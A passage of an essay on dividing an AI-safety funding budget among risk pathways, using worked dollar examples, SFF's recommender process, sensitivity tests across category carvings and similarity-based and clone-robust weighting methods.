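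But even in this case the totals can mislead if a pathway already has more than its target. Suppose others spend $80m on rogue AI, which is $10m over its target, and $5m on each of the other four pathways. The funder cannot take back the extra $10m, so every other pathway should get a little less than its target, and the best grant to misuse is $31.9m. If the funder looks only at carving A's category totals, it counts the extra $10m toward the misalignment line, underestimates what the rest of that line still needs, and gives misuse $35m.

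### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Instead of drawing curves, many people who compare causes estimate marginal value by multiplying three factors. Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013, and 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula. As the essay *Against neglectedness* sets out, *scale* is the good done by solving 1% of a problem, *solvability* is the percentage solved by a 1% increase in resources, and *neglectedness* is the percentage increase that one more dollar or person represents. When they are multiplied, the percentages cancel:

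$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

The result does not depend on how broadly the funder defines the problem, as long as all three factors use the same definition. Suppose misuse accounts for 20 points of expected harm, half of them from biological attacks, and the world spends $40m a year to prevent misuse, including $10m to prevent biological attacks. A $1m project to screen DNA orders would remove 0.05 points, which is 0.5% of the harm from biological attacks or 0.25% of the harm from all misuse.

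| Definition used | Scale (points per 1% solved) | Solvability (% solved per 1% more money) | Neglectedness (% more money per extra $1m) | Points removed per extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks throughout | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Misuse throughout | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Misuse for scale only | 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Misuse for scale and solvability | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 |

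The top two rows both match the 0.05 points that the project actually removes. The bottom two combine the large scale of misuse with the small amount spent on countering biological attacks, which makes the project look two or four times as good as it is. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to these back-of-the-envelope estimates, lists this among the common mistakes. This one is easy to make, because people arguing for a new programme naturally describe the whole danger and then point out how few people work on one particular response.

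The same guide warns against assuming that people can make progress on every part of a problem, and recommends defining the problem to cover only what people today can predictably affect. It also advises care with the common assumption that solvability does not vary much. In the DNA example, an analyst who used misuse's solvability of 0.10 for biological attacks would double the project's estimated value, even with scale and neglectedness correctly measured for biological attacks. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, so analysts are strongly tempted to give every category the same figure. Doing so makes the answer depend on the list of categories again.

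If returns are logarithmic, solvability in this formula stays the same however much money arrives, so resources should be proportional to scale multiplied by solvability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers someone who thinks one cause is 100 times as tractable (easy to make progress on) as another that is about 300 times larger in scale. On those numbers, the smaller cause should get about a third as much as the larger one. The post calls a hundredfold difference in tractability a very strong claim, which requires that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger cause. The last could well be true of gradual disempowerment, so a funder should not assume that it is about as solvable as misuse.

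### Projects that help with several risks

The formula also goes wrong if a project helps with more than one problem and the funder counts only one of them. Suppose a funder compares three projects by how many points of expected harm each would remove per $1m:

| Project | Rogue AI | Secretly loyal AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Tests of whether a system could escape | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
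| Checks on staff who could plant a loyalty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Audits do the most good. Under carving A, where both pathways belong to misalignment, the misalignment team counts all 0.45 points and funds audits. Under carving B, the misalignment team is responsible only for rogue AI, so it scores audits at 0.30 and prefers escape tests. The concentration team scores audits at 0.15 and prefers staff checks. If each team has money for one project, neither chooses audits, although both would benefit if someone else funded them.

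The simplest remedy is to score every project against every pathway and add up the results. If the teams must keep separate budgets, they can share the cost. Suppose the misalignment team pays two-thirds of each $1m for audits and the concentration team pays one-third. Each team then gets 0.45 points per $1m of its own money, which is more than it would get from the project it would otherwise have chosen. Lightcone Commons has a version of this for funders who want the same project. The funders split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both want to give, and the one who wants to give more pays for anything beyond that.

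Adding up the benefits of separate projects can also overstate their total. If audits would catch 60% of rogue systems, and monitoring would independently catch 50%, the two together would catch 80%, because monitoring catches half of the 40% that audits miss. Once the funder has paid for audits, monitoring adds 20 percentage points instead of 50. Ranking by marginal value can handle this in principle, since $V$ covers all the projects together, but the evaluator then has to judge combinations of projects as well as single ones. This is a fair argument for keeping some categories, because a specialist who sees all the proposals on rogue AI is more likely to notice that two of them overlap.

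### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund does it

SFF is the best-documented AI safety funder that ranks projects this way. Its evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each application they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. SFF draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how useful it would be to let each one direct another dollar.

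Software then gives out the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, and then to the application with the highest current value on that recommender's curves. Doubling all of a recommender's numbers would not change the allocation, so recommenders with incomparable values do not have to agree on a unit. In 2025 the funder could also adjust the final amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

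SFF still has the curves after allocating its budget, so it can work out what it would fund next. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, it simulated adding $5m to the budget and published the results for other donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has categories, which it calls tracks, and since 2024 it has run a Freedom track and a Fairness track alongside its Main track. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), both values matter to everyone, but each tends to have champions on only one side of politics, so SFF gives each value recommenders who believe in it. Applicants can flag a proposal for either track, but recommenders in all three can fund any eligible application. In 2025 METR, which tests what AI systems can do, got money from all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $46,000 from the Main track and $1.56m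 from the Freedom track. If it had been limited to one track, the choice would have had a large effect on its income.

The table combines Manifund's figures for 2026 with SFF's announcements for 2025 and 2024. The "synthetic mean" is a simulated recommender whose curves are an average of everyone else's.

| Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | $11.78m | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
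| Freedom track | $3.29m | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness track | $2.26m | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69m | $3.58m | – | $10.40m |

SFF's call for applications listed the Freedom track's budget as $2–4m, but the track gave almost eight times the upper figure. The Freedom track had three recommenders and the Main track had six, so the money was not divided in proportion to the number of recommenders either. At an organisation with fixed budgets, the Freedom recommenders would have had to stop at $4m.

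The tracks are groups of people with particular values, not kinds of AI risk, so the change does not show that funders cared more about freedom or about concentration of power. Avoiding concentrations of authority is a concern of the Freedom track, and concentration of wealth and power is a concern of the Fairness track, so a project to prevent coups could fit either. The round also changed in other ways. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and supplied $29.03m of the $63.13m, and recommenders had about 200 applications to consider instead of about 120. The funders may have trusted the three Freedom recommenders, or those recommenders may have seen more use for large grants.

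To measure the effect of the tracks, SFF would need to compare results for the same applications, recommenders and funders under different tracks, and no such comparison exists. The figures show that a process with categories can let money move between them, but that doesn't mean the categories had no effect.

The 2025 figures are a reason not to read much into any track total. SFF broke down the same $34.33m both by the recommenders' track and by what applicants had flagged. Freedom recommenders gave 41% of the money, but applications flagged only for freedom got 3%, and those flagged for both values got another 31%. SFF says its recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful.

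Tracks probably matter most when SFF chooses its recommenders. Without a Freedom track, SFF might not have invited the three people who directed $31.22m. The number of seats in a track also affects the synthetic mean, which in 2025 gave each recommender equal influence. Three of the 12 recommenders were in the Freedom track, so together they had a quarter of the influence on the mean. If SFF had split the track in two and given each half three seats, Freedom recommenders would have held six of 15 seats and had 40% of the influence.

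SFF's separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement are much more like ordinary category budgets. SFF expected to give $2–4m in each. Each round has its own recommenders, and SFF considers an application in only one of them. A project on how AI systems will treat animals therefore cannot compete for the climate money, however good it is.

### Guessing the value of the next dollar

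Ranking projects this way depends on estimates of how much good the next dollar would do, and for AI risks nobody can check those estimates. A modest error can move a lot of money. In the $12m example, the evaluator put the initial value of loyalty tests at 6 units per $1m, falling by 1 for each $1m spent. If the initial value had been 8, with the same rate of decline, the tests would have received $4.5m instead of $3m, and DNA screening would have received $1m instead of $2m.

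Evaluators may also draw curves that do not match their own opinions. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round describes a colleague whose curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7m. The colleague changed some of them after the recommender objected. (Someone who may have been that colleague commented that the numbers made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.) Setting the same limit for every applicant works as a maximum share, and large organisations can get around it by submitting several applications, which SFF allows for distinct projects.

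Evaluators also find it hard to ignore categories. The same recommender says SFF asked them to spend one hour looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in it. That leaves about 20 seconds per application, enough to see that a proposal is about biosecurity or AI policy but little else. SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of them. But if an evaluator sets a proposal aside because of the kind of work it describes, later calculations won't include it.

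Even a careful estimate depends on how large the risk is, and people judge that differently depending on how the risks are grouped. Suppose one project would remove 1% of the expected harm from open seizures of power, and another at the same price would remove 0.75% of the expected harm from misuse. With the considered weights of 15 and 20, both remove 0.15 points. But under carving A, the advisers with a mild pull towards equal shares gave weights of 19.6 and 23.3, which puts the seizure project ahead by 0.196 points to 0.175. Under carving B they gave 14.4 and 21.3, which puts the misuse project ahead by 0.160 to 0.144. The funder's choice therefore depends on which list the advisers saw, even though it has no category budgets and ranks the projects correctly.

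A funder can reduce this problem by separating the two parts of the estimate. Evaluators estimate only the fraction of each pathway's harm that a project would remove, and the funder multiplies those fractions by a single set of pathway weights that its advisers have already checked for consistency. Some fractions will still be much easier to guess than others. For example, evaluators can count how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, but they have no similar count for the loss of human influence.

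## Testing a division by redrawing its categories

A funder can find out how much its budget depends on the risk categories by redrawing them and calculating the budget again, whichever rule it uses to divide the money. Statisticians have a similar check. Before analysing data, researchers make choices such as which participants to exclude. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) describes such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory, which is also true of most boundaries between AI risks. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed analysing every reasonable version of the data to see how much the conclusions change and which choices change them most.

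### The procedure

A funder can do the same with a budget in six steps:

1. Write down the pathways and keep them fixed. Chin describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, such as an AI model that can help make biological weapons, the release of a pathogen, and mass deaths. A pathway written this way stays the same when its heading changes.
2. List the pathways whose category is in dispute, and every placement that informed people would accept for each. Do this before anyone calculates any money.
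3. Combine the placements in every possible way. Someone who tests only a few carvings can choose the ones that support the budget they already prefer.
4. Apply the same rule to each carving, including the same method of dividing a category's money among its pathways.
5. Report the lowest and highest amount for each pathway, and which disputed placement affects it most.
6. Split one pathway in two and repeat the calculation, because a rule can ignore the categories and still depend on the list of pathways.

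In the $100m example, secretly loyal AI could go under misalignment, concentration or misuse. Gradual disempowerment could go under misalignment or concentration, or have its own line. Combining these options gives nine sets of categories, including A and B. The table shows the range across all nine for each of four methods.

| Pathway | Equal shares | $10m minimum per category, the rest by weight | Proportional shares, new weights for each carving | Proportional shares, fixed weights |
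|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | $11.1–33.3m | $28.8–34.5m | $27.8–34.6m | $35m |
| Secretly loyal AI | $11.1–16.7m | $8.2–11.0m | $10.5–12.3m | $10m |
| Open seizure of power | $11.1–33.3m | $13.8–20.5m | $14.0–19.6m | $15m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | $12.5–33.3m | $18.7–24.0m | $18.0–23.3m | $20m |
| Gradual disempowerment | $11.1–25.0m | $17.1–22.0m | $17.5–21.3m | $20m |

The column with new weights assumes that advisers reweigh the categories each time the categories are redrawn, with the same mild pull towards equal shares as in the earlier example ($\lambda = 0.25$).

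### Reading the ranges

A wide range means that the rule or the weights depend on the categories. To find out which, the funder can run the test again with one fixed set of pathway weights. If the range disappears, as it does for proportional shares, the weights caused it, and the funder should ask its advisers to make them consistent. If the range remains, as it does for the $10m minimum, the rule caused it, and the funder should change the rule. The second run is needed to tell these two cases apart because their results, shown in the two middle columns, look almost the same.

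The nine results also show that a board worried about its misuse funding should first settle where secretly loyal AI belongs. Under equal shares, work on criminals and terrorists gets an average of $30.6m when secretly loyal AI is under another heading, but $15.3m when the two share the misuse line. Depending on where gradual disempowerment is placed, the average varies only from $20.8m to $27.8m.

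A narrow range is reassuring only if the sets of categories tested differ substantially. If the funder had already decided to put secretly loyal AI under concentration, it would have tested just three sets, and the budget for open seizure would have ranged from $11.1m to $16.7m instead of up to $33.3m.

A narrow range can also miss the right answer. With new weights for each carving, rogue AI gets between $27.8m and $34.6m, but the advisers' considered weight would give it $35m. The pull towards equal shares lowers its funding under all nine carvings, so comparing the carvings can't reveal the full error. Giving every pathway the same amount would produce no range, and only the sixth step would reveal the problem.

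The funder has to judge how much variation to tolerate, and should do so before seeing the results. One reasonable limit is the size of a typical grant. If redrawing the categories moves less money than that, it probably won't change which projects get funded.

### Averaging over several carvings

A funder that can't choose between the nine ways of drawing the categories might calculate the budget under each and take the average, which avoids having to decide where secret loyalties belong. With equal shares, the averages are $21.1m for rogue AI, $14.0m for secretly loyal AI, $21.1m for open seizure, $25.5m for misuse and $18.2m for gradual disempowerment.

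They might argue instead about which carvings to include. Chin mentions a scheme that divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. Gradual disempowerment would probably be alone in the accumulative category, so an equal split would give it $50m. Adding this carving to the other nine raises gradual disempowerment's average to $21.4m. A supporter of that work would therefore have reason to propose the addition, and could then propose slight variations on it. The funder could limit this by giving each carving a weight that its variations must share, but would have to decide what counts as a variation.

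Averaging also keeps any fault that occurs under every set of categories. Rogue AI and open seizure get the same average amount, although one has more than twice the weight of the other, because the equal-shares rule ignores the weights however the categories are drawn. I would use averaging only as a stopgap, for a funder that has to publish a budget before its advisers agree on weights.

### Two-level budgets and transfers

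Many organisations set totals at one level and choose projects at another. Varmus (1997), then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), described to Congress how Congress and the administration agree on the agency's funding before the agency spends any of it. A funder does something similar when its board sets a total for each category and its teams choose the grants.

The board can keep the totals from depending on the carving by deciding what each pathway should get and adding up the amounts under each heading. This works only if the teams roughly follow the pathway amounts. Under carving B, a concentration team free to spend its $25m as it liked could put all of it into open seizure and leave nothing for secret loyalties. The board can allow some freedom but ask each team to report its spending by pathway and explain any large departure from the planned amounts.

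Transfers between teams can correct bad totals. In the $12m example with loyalty tests under misalignment, moving $4m from misuse to misalignment makes the returns equal and recovers all the good lost to the fixed budgets. If loyalty tests are under misuse, moving $1m produces the same final division. Transfers therefore remove the effect of the categories, but only if they continue until the returns are equal.

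When loyalty tests are categorized under misalignment, moving only $2m recovers three-quarters of the loss, because the first dollars moved make the most difference. The division still depends partly on the categories, since DNA screening is left with $4m under that placement but $2m under the other.

Honest estimates are hard to get because a team that expects to lose money has a reason to exaggerate the value of its projects. An outside evaluator could review the weakest grants each team made and the best proposals it turned down. If the misalignment team's best rejected proposals are clearly better than the misuse team's weakest grants, money should move from misuse to misalignment.

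### Giving less to categories that resemble each other

Another repair keeps the categories but gives less to those that overlap. The mathematics comes from ecology, where many measures of diversity treat six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, correct this by giving each pair of species a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). If $p_j$ is the proportion of species $j$ and $Z_{ij}$ is its similarity to species $i$, then

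$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

is the average similarity between species $i$ and an individual picked at random. It measures how ordinary the species is in that community. Diversity is high when the average individual is not very ordinary:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The number $q$ controls how much attention common species get compared with rare ones. At $q = 2$, diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. (The formula needs a limit at $q = 1$ and at infinity.)

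Merging two identical species leaves this measure unchanged, and splitting one species into two very similar ones changes it only slightly. In Leinster and Cobbold's example, three unrelated species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of 30% each. Diversity at infinite $q$ depends only on the most ordinary species. It doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species are treated as completely different, but rises only to about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.9.

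To divide a budget, it helps to know which proportions maximize diversity. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) proves that some set of proportions does this for every value of $q$ at once. In its example of a pond with one species of newt and two species of frog, the best proportions are 47.8% newts and 26.1% for each frog species. The newts get nearly half because the two frog species are similar and partly duplicate each other.

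At the best proportions, every category that receives money is equally ordinary. To find these proportions, the funder can solve $Zw = 1$ for the numbers $w$, so that $(Zw)_i$ equals 1 for every category, and then scale them to add up to 100%. This works when no number is negative and the similarities are fairly low, as they are here.

Take misalignment, misuse, concentration and gradual disempowerment. Suppose gradual disempowerment has a similarity of 0.4 to misalignment and to concentration, and all the other pairs have a similarity of 0. Misalignment and concentration are in the same position, so both get the same number $x$. If misuse gets $y$ and gradual disempowerment gets $z$, the equations are

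$$x + 0.4z = 1, \qquad y = 1, \qquad z + 0.8x = 1.$$

Substituting $x = 1 - 0.4z$ into the last equation gives $0.68z = 0.2$, so $z$ is about 0.294 and $x$ about 0.882. The four numbers add up to about 3.059, and dividing each by that total gives the shares in the table's third row.

| Similarity of gradual disempowerment to misalignment and to concentration | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
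|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.2 | 25.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| 0.4 | 28.8% | 32.7% | 28.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

With three unrelated categories, misuse would get 33.3% of the budget. Adding a category for gradual disempowerment reduces that to 25% under equal shares, but only to 32.7% under this method if the similarity is 0.4. Misuse's share therefore barely changes when another category is split.

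Gradual disempowerment's share of a $100m budget falls from $9.6m to nothing when the similarity rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a difference no adviser could reliably judge. Leinster and Meckes show that every category is guaranteed some money if each one's similarities to the others add up to less than 1. At 0.5, gradual disempowerment's similarities add up to exactly 1, so the guarantee no longer applies. Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and many of pine, where removing a pine can increase diversity by making room for less ordinary trees. This defence is weaker for a budget, because little of the work on gradual disempowerment would stop a rogue AI or a coup.

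The funder also has to choose the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no standard way to do this, and reply that diversity is subjective because it depends on which characteristics matter. Funders who disagree about where gradual disempowerment belongs could therefore also disagree about its similarities. A funder that compared risks by their remedies would give it low similarities to the other risks, while one that agreed with Davidson about who ends up with power might give it a similarity of 0.9 to concentration of power.

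### Clone-robust weights

Researchers in AI alignment have found the same problem with near-duplicate answers. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a reward function that scores answers to match those preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies of an answer can substantially change the scores produced by a standard version of this method. They also tested the effect on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance scored highest at first, but descriptions of art overtook them once the data included extra near-copies.

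Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With these weights, adding the copies hardly changed the scores. The experiment used one question and simulated people, so it does not show how often copies cause problems in practice.

These weights can differ greatly between near-identical items, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three answers at corners of a square, weighted 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When they add a fourth answer close to one of the heavier ones, the new answer gets 39.5% and the one beside it falls from 37.5% to 2.5%. A team could therefore create a budget line very similar to another team's and take most of that team's budget.

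Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead require that every item gets some weight, that similar items get similar weights, and that adding a near-copy changes only the weights of nearby items. They also require that items in symmetrical positions get equal weights, and that small changes to the items cause only small changes in the weights. Gradual disempowerment's share of zero in the earlier table violates the first requirement.

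Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any measure of distance. They choose a threshold and link every pair of items closer than that. Items that are linked to each other, and to exactly the same other items, form a group. In the simplest version, every group gets an equal share, which is split equally among its members. They repeat this for many thresholds and average the results. Applied to a budget, the method divides money first among categories and then within them, and averages the result over many sets of categories determined by the distances.

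The table compares gradual disempowerment's share under this method and the ecological one. It uses 1 minus similarity as the distance between two categories and weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally.

| Similarity of gradual disempowerment to other categories | Share that maximises diversity | Share using thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to misalignment and to concentration | 9.6% | 25.0% |
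| 0.5 to misalignment and to concentration | 0% | 25.0% |
| 0.9 to concentration only | 17.2% | 17.5% |

The methods give nearly the same result when gradual disempowerment is almost a copy of concentration, but completely different results when it partly resembles two categories that have nothing in common. In that case, thresholds never group it with either category, because its links differ from theirs, so it keeps a full share. The ecological method treats it as mostly redundant and can give it a smaller share than an outright copy would get. Most disputes about AI risk categories involve this kind of partial overlap, so a funder would have to choose a method as well as the similarities.

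Neither method accounts for expected harm. Misuse receives a large share in the worked example only because no other category resembles it. The weights are therefore a correction to equal shares, and a funder with sound estimates of harm should use those estimates instead. It could still use similarity to divide a fixed pool for minimum funding. If three categories share a $30m pool and the funder adds gradual disempowerment at a similarity of 0.4, misuse's minimum falls from $10m to $9.8m, whereas an equal split would reduce it to $7.5m.

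### Reasons to keep some dependence

Fixed categories can be worth keeping despite their drawbacks. Specialists find better projects when they know their budget in advance, and a board can hold someone responsible for a category that has a stable name and total. If the categories change every year, it is hard to tell whether a team has failed or just lost some of its pathways.

In the $12m example, the specialists would need to make each dollar do about 14% more good to make up for what the fixed budgets lose if loyalty tests are under misalignment, but only about 1% more if the tests are under misuse. A funder that runs this calculation might keep its teams but move one project from one team to another.

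Protecting a neglected risk is another good reason to reserve a budget for it. Gradual disempowerment, for example, may have few strong proposals because few people work on it, and few people may enter the field because there is no money for it. A reserved budget can draw people in, even if its first grants do less good than grants elsewhere. The money should stay reserved for that pathway if it is later listed under a different heading. The reservation also needs a review date, because if several years pass without good proposals, the problem may be one that money can't fix.

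### Splitting a category to gain money

Teams that know the rule may redraw the categories to increase their own budgets. Under equal shares in carving B, the misuse team could raise its $25m to $40m by splitting its category into cyberattacks and biological attacks, and to $57.1m by splitting it into four.

Proportional shares remove this reward only if the weights stay fixed. If the funder asks for weights again after the split, and the advisers have the mild pull towards equal shares, funding for misuse rises from $21.3m to $25m. The team need not be dishonest for this to happen, since people who work on biological attacks will naturally notice how those attacks differ from cyberattacks.

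Separate units can multiply, as they have at NIH. In *Managing Biomedical Research to Prevent and Cure Disease in the 21st Century*, Varmus urged Congress to counter the growth in the number of institutes and centers and to strengthen the director's authority. NIH had 27 by then and had recently been adding about five a decade. Varmus proposed combining the institutes into five large units and a central one, but acknowledged that the institutes' advocates helped NIH's budget and that mergers would be politically difficult. A new budget line can therefore attract money as well as divide it, which makes it harder to refuse.

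Clone-robust weights limit the gain from copying. In a simulation by Berriaud and colleagues, a campaign adds 20 near-copies of a post to a news feed of 26. With equal weights, the campaign takes up almost half the feed. Their method reduces this to about the share of a few independent posts, however many copies there are. But it also reduces the share of six similar posts by independent users, because it cannot distinguish a campaign from real agreement using distances alone. Copies placed just beyond the largest distance threshold can escape the discount. A team could try to escape it in the same way by describing its new category in unfamiliar terms.

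A simpler defence is to fund every new line from the category it was split from. The misuse team could still put virologists and network engineers under different managers, but the two lines would share the original $25m. To get more, the team would have to persuade the board to raise the weight of a pathway while considering the weights of all the others.
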